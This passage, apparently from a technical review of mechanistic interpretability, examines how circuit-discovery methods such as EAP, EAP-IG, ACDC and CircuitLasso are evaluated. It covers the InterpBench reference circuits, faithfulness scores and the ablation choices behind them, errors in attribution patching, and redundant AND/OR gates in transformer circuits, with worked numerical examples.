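To build one of the 85, they start with a compiled network and assign each head and MLP in its circuit to a counterpart in the same layer of a new, untrained network. Training then repeats these steps:

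1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the compiled network on the base, but overwrite one circuit node with its value on the source. Do the same with its counterpart in the new network, and penalise the new network for any difference between the two outputs.
3. Run the new network on the base again, this time overwriting a node that has no counterpart. Penalise any departure from the correct answer for the base.
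4. Run the new network on the base without changing anything, and penalise wrong answers.

Steps 2 and 4 come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training, which does not check the nodes outside the circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in a single node. The new network could do the same but also have two nodes that add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the network passes steps 2 and 4. Step 3 detects them. With a base input of 5, the output is 17, but if the node that adds x takes its value from a source input of 2, the output drops to 14. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without step 3 often had nodes outside the circuit that affected the answer.

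InterpBench trained its 16 main networks until each passed the tests in steps 2 and 3 on all of its validation data. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do. For the proportion task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of an ordinarily trained network and the InterpBench network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

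However, the guarantee depends on the type of ablation. Training uses resampling, and single nodes outside the circuit have almost no effect under resampling or mean ablation, but some have large effects under zero ablation. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median node outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Conversely, in a network that detects spam keywords, resampling a circuit node changed the answer every time, but zeroing it never did. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

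Step 3 also tests only one outside node at a time, so it can miss nodes that back each other up. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the outside nodes together, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They suggest that such a large intervention pushes the activations outside their normal range. For the 69 networks added later, they changed step 3 to overwrite a random half of the outside nodes at once, to discourage backups. When *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* resampled everything outside the circuit in ten of these later networks, the reference circuits still gave the full network's answer 97% to 100% of the time.

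The list of true edges is less certain than the list of true nodes, because training intervenes only on whole nodes. InterpBench's own evaluation also keeps or removes whole nodes, and a node it keeps can send its output along any of its outgoing edges. To reproduce this with edges, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* had to keep every outgoing edge of each circuit node. In the largest case, this expanded the reference from 30 edges to 587. Many of the added edges probably carry nothing important, but whether a method is marked wrong for returning one depends on which list is used.

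### CircuitLasso's errors on InterpBench

Yin and colleagues used the listed edges to test CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without patching or gradients. It records the activations of all components over many prompts and then tries to predict each component from those that come before it. If X is the matrix of activations, with a row for each component and a column for each prompt, CircuitLasso looks for the weights A that minimise

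‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term is the prediction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A non-zero weight from component i to component j becomes an edge, so a higher λ gives a smaller circuit. Because the method doesn't intervene on the model, an edge can reflect correlation rather than influence. When Yin and colleagues applied it to concept-like features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", probably because such words often share a sentence.

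Each circuit's score is its *structural Hamming distance* from the reference, which here is the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones. Over the 16 main networks and an IOI task, the average distance was 3.16 for CircuitLasso, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34. The table separates missed edges from spurious ones for the 16 main networks, whose references have 53 edges in total.

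| Method | Missed edges per network | Spurious edges per network | Missed edges as a share of all errors | Edges returned in all 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% | 30 |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% | 35 |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% | 31 |

The last column, which follows from the paper's results for each network, largely explains the split. For any circuit,

missed edges − spurious edges = edges in the reference − edges in the circuit.

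All three methods returned far fewer than 53 edges, so missed edges had to outnumber spurious ones. If they had returned exactly 53, the numbers of missed and spurious edges would have been equal. The shares of 72% to 81% therefore reflect how strict the thresholds were, and Yin and colleagues do not say how they set them.

The small reference circuits also make the distances hard to interpret. The 16 networks have 53 true edges in total, so an empty circuit, which misses all of them but has no spurious edges, has an average distance of 53/16, or 3.3. EAP's average distance is 3.1. On the network that classifies number sequences as rising, falling or constant, all three methods returned two spurious edges and none of the three true ones, which is worse than an empty circuit. That network and one other account for all of CircuitLasso's spurious edges.

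Small networks also have few edges that a method could wrongly include. A network with two layers and four heads per layer has 54 edges. If about three of them are true, EAP-IG's average of 0.54 spurious edges is roughly 1% of the irrelevant ones. Suppose the same rates held for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, with half of the 262 true edges missed and 1% of the other 31,738 included. There would be 131 missed edges and 317 spurious ones, so missed edges would make up 29% of the errors instead of 75%. Nobody has shown that the rates carry over, but the calculation shows how much the split between missed and spurious edges depends on the size of the graph.

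Some of the missed edges may not be mistakes. One of the 16 networks performs the proportion-of-x's task, and its reference has four edges. All three methods found three of them, missed one and added nothing. The missed edge could be the one that carries the positions. Positions don't vary between prompts, so neither resampling nor a regression across prompts would detect that edge. EAP-IG also found exactly one edge in each of the nine networks with two-edge references. This regularity suggests a common cause, perhaps a difference in how the method and the benchmark define edges. Yin and colleagues do not say which edges the methods missed, so neither explanation is certain.

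### Accuracy or agreement with a convention

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a correct circuit unless someone also specifies the ablation and the measure. A recall of 60% on IOI means that a method found 60% of the edges in the circuit that Wang and colleagues obtained by studying only attention heads and using mean ablation. If Miller and colleagues are right, other reasonable choices would have given a different circuit, and perhaps a different ranking of methods.

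Gupta and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is a problem with manual circuits, and that networks with built-in circuits supply the missing ground truth. Building in the circuit does remove doubt about which algorithm the network runs, but researchers still need a convention. Even the compiled proportion network has two correct edge sets, and the InterpBench circuits hold up under the ablation used to train them but not always under zero ablation. Once researchers fix the ablation and the graph, they can test by experiment whether an edge matters, and a comparison is fair if the method and the reference use the same ablation and graph.

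The InterpBench networks are unrealistic because each is tiny and performs a single task, whereas a language model performs a great many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still informative as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on such simple networks will not succeed on large ones. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. In their tests, ACDC was about as good as EAP-IG and far better than EAP, but they also noticed that gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients would handicap EAP, which relies on gradients, and ordinary models may not have this problem. Syed and colleagues had earlier used manual circuits as the reference and found that EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

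## What faithfulness measures and what it overlooks

Most behaviours have no reference circuit listing the true edges, so researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. Because this test compares only outputs, it detects a missed or spurious component only if that component changes the output under the chosen ablation.

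### Two ways to calculate faithfulness

One formula compares complete predictions. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the score of a circuit C is

F(C) = −(average over prompts of KL(full model ‖ C)).

A score of zero means that the circuit's predictions are identical to the model's, and lower scores are worse.

The other formula uses a task measure m, usually the logit difference, and expresses the circuit's result as a share of what there is to recover. *MIB* defines it as

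f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated.

The IOI prompt pair used to illustrate activation patching had a logit difference of 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. If the ablation inserts corrupted values, the empty circuit behaves like the corrupted run, so the denominator is 7.014. Four possible circuits would score as follows.

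| Circuit's logit difference | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | (−3.5 + 2.738) / 7.014 | −11% |
| 3.0 | (3.0 + 2.738) / 7.014 | 82% |
| 4.276 | (4.276 + 2.738) / 7.014 | 100% |
| 5.0 | (5.0 + 2.738) / 7.014 | 110% |

A circuit with a faithfulness score of 110% favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that lower the right name's logit, such as the Negative Name Movers. A score of 110% can therefore be as much a sign of missed components as a score of 90%.

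Some studies leave out the empty circuit and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's. The circuit with a difference of 3.0 then scores 70% instead of 82%. Wang and colleagues used this ratio for their manual IOI circuit, which scored 87%.

Normalised recovery and KL divergence can disagree about the same circuit. On IOI, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. On one prompt, it might give 49% to the right name, 1.4% to the wrong one and 49.6% to all other words. A circuit that gave them 87.5%, 2.5% and 10% would have the same logit difference, 3.56, and so a normalised recovery of 100%. Yet its KL divergence would be about 0.50, even if it divided the 10% among the other words in the same proportions as the model. The manual IOI circuit's divergence was 0.44. The probability lost from the other words matters if the circuit should explain why the model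 expects a name at all, but not if it only has to explain the choice between the two names.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still lack components the model would use in other circumstances. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant ones. Completeness is meant to catch missed components, and minimality spurious ones.

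To test completeness, they remove the same set of components K from both the circuit and the full model, then compare the results:

incompleteness = |m(C without K) − m(N without K)|.

A circuit that contains the Name Movers but not their backups may match the full model perfectly while the Name Movers work. To test for such omissions, researchers remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. If K is the set of Name Movers, the backups take over in the model and might keep its logit difference at 3.0, while the circuit's drops to 0.2. The gap of 2.8 means that the circuit is missing something. In a complete circuit the gap is small for every K, but a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sets, so researchers can test only some of them.

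Minimality also needs a set K. A component v passes if there is at least one K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|.

If two heads back each other up, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would look spurious. But after one has been removed, removing the other has a large effect. The IOI circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

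Later studies often use substitutes that take less computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, minimality is just the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains, which measures the circuit's size but not whether any of its edges are spurious. The same study tests *necessity* by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model can still do the task. It covers 75 ACDC circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a word. Each prompt shows five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target.

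Removing any of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to 0.44% or less, so every circuit passed the necessity test. But when the researchers ran ACDC three times under the same condition on the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, and each circuit lacked many edges that the others contained. A circuit needs only one indispensable part to pass the test, so passing is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

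### Scores that cover many circuit sizes

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, and therefore one threshold. *MIB* compares methods without choosing a threshold, by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If k is the share of the model's edges in circuit C_k, its two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1.

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so zero is best. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025), so the benchmark can compare methods that select nodes with methods that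 select edges.

Suppose a method's faithfulness at the ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The areas come to:

| Share of edges in the circuit | Contribution to CPR | Contribution to CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.345 | 0.045 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.525 | 0.025 |
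| Total | 1.068 | 0.106 |

Small circuits contribute little to the CMD because they occupy little of the range of sizes. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the edges is about 1,600, more than any of the manual reference circuits contains. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the 0.0308 that Nikankin and colleagues reported for their greedy baseline on IOI. Averaging over sizes removes the need to choose a threshold, but it gives most of the weight to circuits so large that nobody would try to interpret them.

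*MIB* has two scores because researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. CPR suits finding the components that help the model do the task. It has no upper limit, so a method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that the model uses but that lower the right answer's logit. CMD is meant for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of these negative components.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods that find negative components. Suppose five components contribute 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1.5, which add up to a logit difference of 3.5. A method that ranks by absolute effect first selects the components worth 2 and −1.5, giving a difference of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 14%. A method that ignores negative components selects 2 and 1 and reaches 86%. With four components, the first method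 does better, because its 71% is closer to 100% than the second method's 143%. The objection is therefore right for some circuit sizes, and the effect on the overall CMD depends on how many positive components it takes to offset the negative ones.

Neither score counts missed or spurious components. The benchmark measures these separately, using the area under the ROC curve on a small model with a built-in IOI circuit.

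### How the test changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score can vary widely between versions of the test. Miller and colleagues varied the test for the manual IOI circuit one choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablation at every token position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
| More sentences in the average used for mean ablation | Higher |
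| Answer is the second name mentioned instead of the first | Higher |
| Percentage calculated for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. If Wang and colleagues had used one of these instead of the version that gave 87%, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have included different edges. There is often no single correct version, because the ablation helps define the task, as it did for the compiled proportion network.

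The order of averaging and dividing matters because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Averaging the differences before dividing gives a score of 2.1/2.25, or 93%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On a prompt where the model's difference is only 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

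Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The IOI circuit matches the model on average because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, but it doesn't match the model on many individual prompts. A confidence interval around the average doesn't show this, because adding prompts narrows the interval without reducing the spread between prompts. KL divergence is never negative, so differences on one prompt can't cancel differences on another, but the average can still be good when the circuit matches the model poorly on a few prompts.

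Part of the spread is systematic. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares IOI circuits that EAP found in GPT-2 from different kinds of sentences. A circuit found on sentences where the first name is the answer had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences, but 0.20 on sentences where the second name is the answer. All four circuits scored higher on the second kind, by 0.32 to 0.45, in line with the difference Miller and colleagues saw in the manual circuit. A circuit found on sentences with three people scored −0.85 on such sentences. A test that mixes several kinds of sentence may therefore give an average that is not accurate for any of them.

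### Listed edges or all outgoing edges

The test also depends on which connections stay intact. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges listed in the circuit. *Source-level* (or node-level) evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one listed edge. An early MLP in GPT-2 small can send its output to hundreds of places. If a circuit lists one of those edges, source-level evaluation keeps them all and tests a much larger circuit than the one the method returned.

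*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edge-level and source-level evaluation on the copying task. The researchers ran ACDC in five conditions, which used words of different frequency, and tested the shared core of edges it selected in all five. The core's accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where its edge-level accuracy was only 0.12. These figures don't apply to whole circuits, which in the largest model already reached an accuracy of 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 0.12.

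Source-level evaluation is the weaker test for missed components. If a method finds a node but misses nine of its ten important edges, the evaluation restores those nine edges and the score doesn't drop.

Keeping extra edges does not always raise the score. When Miller and colleagues switched the IOI circuit from node-level to edge-level ablation, its score rose substantially, and the median rose well above 100% when they also kept to its token positions. The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a model nearly perfect at copying will usually gain from any edge that returns to normal. The logit difference has no such ceiling, and some of the edges that node-level ablation keeps probably lower it. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for any circuit that consists of specific edges.

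### Why similar circuits can differ in faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can share most of their components but differ greatly in faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped with the one from actual activation patching as much as EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful.

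Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit's output can depend entirely on one of them. Removing one edge from a ten-edge circuit leaves an overlap of 90%. The remaining circuit recovers none of the effect if the ten edges formed a single chain from input to output, but 90% of it if they made equal and separate contributions to the output. EAP's failures on subject–verb agreement, which came from one missing edge, were examples of the first case.

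Circuits that overlap little can likewise perform equally well. In the largest Pythia model, two ACDC circuits from the same condition had an average overlap of 0.385, measured as shared edges divided by the edges in either circuit. They were about equally accurate, probably because the model contains redundant paths. EAP-IG circuits of the same size had an overlap of 0.28 with ACDC's, which is not much lower, but their accuracy was 0.02, compared with 0.88 for ACDC's. Recall and precision are therefore poor indicators of whether a circuit works, and a working circuit may score low on both against any one reference.

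### When the less accurate circuit scores higher

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether the score picks the better of two circuits that have the same size. Each circuit received two scores:

- its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured by KL divergence;
- its agreement with the full model on 100 other prompts, called Q.

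Q is how often the circuit, with everything else resampled, gives the same answer as the full model, even when the model is wrong. On Greater-Than, Q is instead how often the predicted year is later than the start year. Each prompt was run with three *donors*, other prompts that supply the replacement activations. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness.

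The researchers first tested circuits they had made by editing reference circuits, not circuits produced by a discovery method. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit, keeping its size the same. On four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronym completion), faithfulness under resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits. When the validation score used zero ablation instead, the Greater-Than rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

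They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing with masks on edges. Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task and returned circuits exactly the size of the reference. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks.

| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss of Q in misranked pairs (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
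| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Misranking was more common among discovered circuits than edited ones, perhaps because the discovered circuits were more alike in quality. EAP-IG's IOI circuits averaged a Q of 98%, for instance, while the edited circuits ranged from nearly perfect to badly broken.

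The researchers attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement values, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which Q differed by at least 0.5 points and the faithfulness ranking was wrong on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and counted a success only if a set corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the other prompts.

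Restoring ablated connections reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, where a group is all the ablated connections into one node. The typical successful restoration at this level covered a single node with 17 incoming connections.

### Is agreement a fair standard?

Q is computed from an ablated circuit, as faithfulness is, so it reflects the model's mechanism only indirectly. The two use different measures, so some of the disagreement between them may come from the choice of standard rather than a fault in the faithfulness score.

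The difference in measures alone can produce a misranking. Suppose the model gives 52% to one answer and 48% to another. Circuit A gives them 48% and 52%, and circuit B gives them 95% and 5%. A's KL divergence is only 0.003, but its top answer differs from the model's. B keeps the top answer with a divergence of 0.77. B therefore scores better on Q and worse on KL, though most people would probably say A is the better account of a model that is almost undecided.

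The study addresses this by repeating the test with two other faithfulness measures. On the four tasks under resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of the pairs of discovered circuits, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%, so the result is not specific to KL. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because all three measures use the strength of the model's preference, which Q doesn't take into account.

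Most of the losses were also small. With 100 prompts and three donors, an IOI circuit gives 300 answers, so each answer is worth 0.33 points. The median loss among the 959 pairs misranked under resampling was 0.67 points, or two answers. Many of those pairs might change order on a new set of prompts. The loss was five points or more in only 36 pairs, fewer than 1% of the 5,316 compared. Faithfulness under resampling was therefore unreliable for choosing between nearly equal circuits, but it rarely led to a much worse one.

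The validation score behind the jump on Greater-Than used zero ablation while Q still used resampling, so the 53.4% measures how often the two ablations disagree about which circuit is better. That disagreement would be a failure of zero ablation only if resampling were the right standard. The same applies to the largest losses in the study. In one InterpBench network, 72% of the edited circuits scored above the built-in circuit under zero ablation, with an average loss of 61 points, but InterpBench trains its circuits to withstand resampling, not zero ablation.

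Some evidence suggests that Q measures something useful. The built-in InterpBench circuits score close to 100%. The manual IOI circuit averaged 99% when the researchers replaced one edge and 48% when they replaced three quarters of its edges. But the docstring reference scores poorly on Q, and the researchers say that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

The restorations are the best evidence for context distortion, because neither the circuits nor Q changed. Still, the experiment allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and many pairs were close. It included no matched random controls and restored connections only in pairs that were already misranked. If the same restorations also reversed many correct rankings, the 96 reversals would mainly show that close rankings are easy to reverse.

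## Why true components are missed

A component that helps to produce a behaviour can still score below the threshold. Sometimes this happens because attribution patching underestimates an effect that activation patching would have shown. In other cases the estimate is accurate, so a better one would not help. Changing that one component may have little effect, perhaps because another component compensates for the change, or the component may lower the measure instead of raising it.

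### Saturated attention

An attention head has to decide how much information to take from each token. The token receiving the information supplies a *query* vector, each token it can draw on supplies a *key* vector, and the dot product of query and key is that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score s changes, the weight on that token is

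weight = eˢ / (eˢ + R),

where R depends on the scores of the other tokens. This is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1. On the flat parts the attention is *saturated*, and the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose R is 1 and s is 4.6 on the clean prompt, which gives a weight of 0.99. Corrupting the key lowers s by 8, and the weight drops to 0.03. If the logit difference changes by 3 for each unit of weight, the true effect is −2.87. But the slope of the curve at the clean value is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by 0.08 and the logit difference by 0.24, about a twelfth of the true effect.

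The gradient also underestimates the change at the other end of the curve, where the weight is small. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6, which takes the weight to about 0.5, whereas the gradient predicts 0.06.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate becomes

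estimated effect = Σ (patched weight − clean weight) × (gradient of L with respect to that weight), summed over the tokens the query can attend to.

The method computes the patched weights by combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. A key affects every later token that attends to it, so the estimate for a key also sums over those tokens' queries. In the example, the method would calculate the fall in weight as 0.96 and get the correct effect, −2.87, because the example has no other nonlinearity. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

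A test of the fix on Pythia-12B used a pair of prompts asking for the country of Barcelona or Beijing. Many of the components whose estimated rank was far below their true rank from activation patching were queries and keys whose attention weights changed a lot. The fix removed most of these errors.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG's averaged gradients also reduce this error. If the score in the example moved in a straight line between the prompts, five blends would give an average slope of 0.117 and an estimated effect of −2.80. But EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, so a score deep in the network may not move in a straight line.

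How much saturation matters depends on what is patched. When *Whose Effect Is It?* patched the model's whole state at one position, 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen. Queries and keys, however, can affect the output only through those weights.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose that noising a component has a direct effect of −5.0 on the logit difference and an indirect effect of +4.5, for a total of −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, as +4.95, the estimated total shrinks by 90%, to −0.05.

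Kramár and colleagues' remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each time it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path that runs through that layer. The component's score is then

score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|, summed over all L layers.

Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, −5.0. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 leaves the estimate at −0.05. The score is (5.0 + 22 × 0.05) / 23, or 0.27, which is more than five times the size of the plain estimate.

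On the Barcelona prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had underestimated most. In two of the three worst cases, the neuron's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Such high ratios would be expected if cancellation caused the underestimates. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

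GradDrop requires L extra backward passes, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a near-cancellation on one prompt pair is often absent on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs. They leave it out for edges, since opposing paths usually leave a node by different edges and each edge gets its own score.

Averaging over prompts can hide components too. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. But they average first when they define the true effect, so such a head would not count as important even under exact activation patching. They also saw a few components that responded to only one name, and whose effects became small when averaged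 over the other names.

### Errors from the rest of the network

The attention fix corrects one nonlinearity, next to the component being patched. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises further downstream. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, the error is

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

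H depends on everything between the component and the output. In three families of models, the curvature of this whole path was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates for MLP neurons with the local curvature alone made them worse. Adding ½ δᵀHδ for the whole path takes one more backward pass per component and reduces the error considerably, as these medians for Pythia-410M show.

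| Component | Error of attribution patching | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before their nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after their nonlinearity | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The two neuron rows show that a local nonlinearity can still matter a great deal, because they differ only in whether the patch comes before or after it. Zhang and Wang also did not compare their correction with the attention fix or GradDrop, so their results don't show that those fixes fail.

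On the IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Because of the error, attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The manual circuit has 26 heads, so keeping only the top 26 would have excluded this head by one place. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Partial recovery like this is typical of saturation, where the curve bends too sharply for a second-order formula. In the softmax example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.24 to −1.16, still far from −2.87. The correction can also overshoot. For IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

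### Redundant components

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that even accurate estimates of single components' effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit changes many components at once.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. The AND and OR gates match the two cases in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where a node needs either all of its inputs or any one of them. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. Chen, Yang and colleagues built all three in a toy transformer where two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a node B. Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The gates work as follows, where x is the sum of the inputs and ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

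| Gate | Formula for B | Both inputs | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the OR gate, noising either input alone leaves B at 1. A ranking method such as EAP therefore scores both edges zero and drops them, so the circuit lacks the gate. ACDC deletes the first edge it visits and keeps the second. Mask learning also keeps one edge, because the circuit needs one to match the model and the size penalty removes the other. The masks' starting values determine which edge it keeps.

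With denoising, restoring either input takes B from 0 to 1, so all three kinds of method find both edges.

For the AND gate, by contrast, noising finds both edges, while a ranking method based on denoising drops both. A greedy search based on denoising keeps only the second edge. Restoring the first edge has no effect by itself, so the search treats it as irrelevant but leaves it restored, and restoring the second then turns B on.

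Chen and colleagues draw two general conclusions:

- Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.
- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

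Completeness here means that the rest of the model can no longer do the task once the circuit is removed. Removing one input disables an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until all its inputs are removed. Consider a network with one gate of each kind and two inputs per gate, which has six edges. A faithful circuit can omit one of the OR gate's inputs and a complete circuit can omit one of the AND gate's inputs, so five edges are enough for either property, but a circuit with both properties needs all six. A method that seeks the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out redundant edges even when it works perfectly.

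### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues solve this by running both interventions and combining the results. In ACDC, they add the increases in divergence from the two directions and compare the sum with τ. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they train one set of masks in each direction and average them, because training on both objectives at once made the gradients interfere. In the toy model, every edge of every gate then has an effect of at least 1.

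Running noising and denoising separately also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

They tested the combined method with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, using IOI, Greater-Than and a task in which the model chooses between pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself". The circuits had 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits left out fewer working alternatives. The difference was largest for EAP, the method that loses both edges of an OR gate.

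Faithfulness clearly improved only for EAP. It stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as the theory predicts, because one edge per OR gate was already enough for a faithful circuit. Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits.

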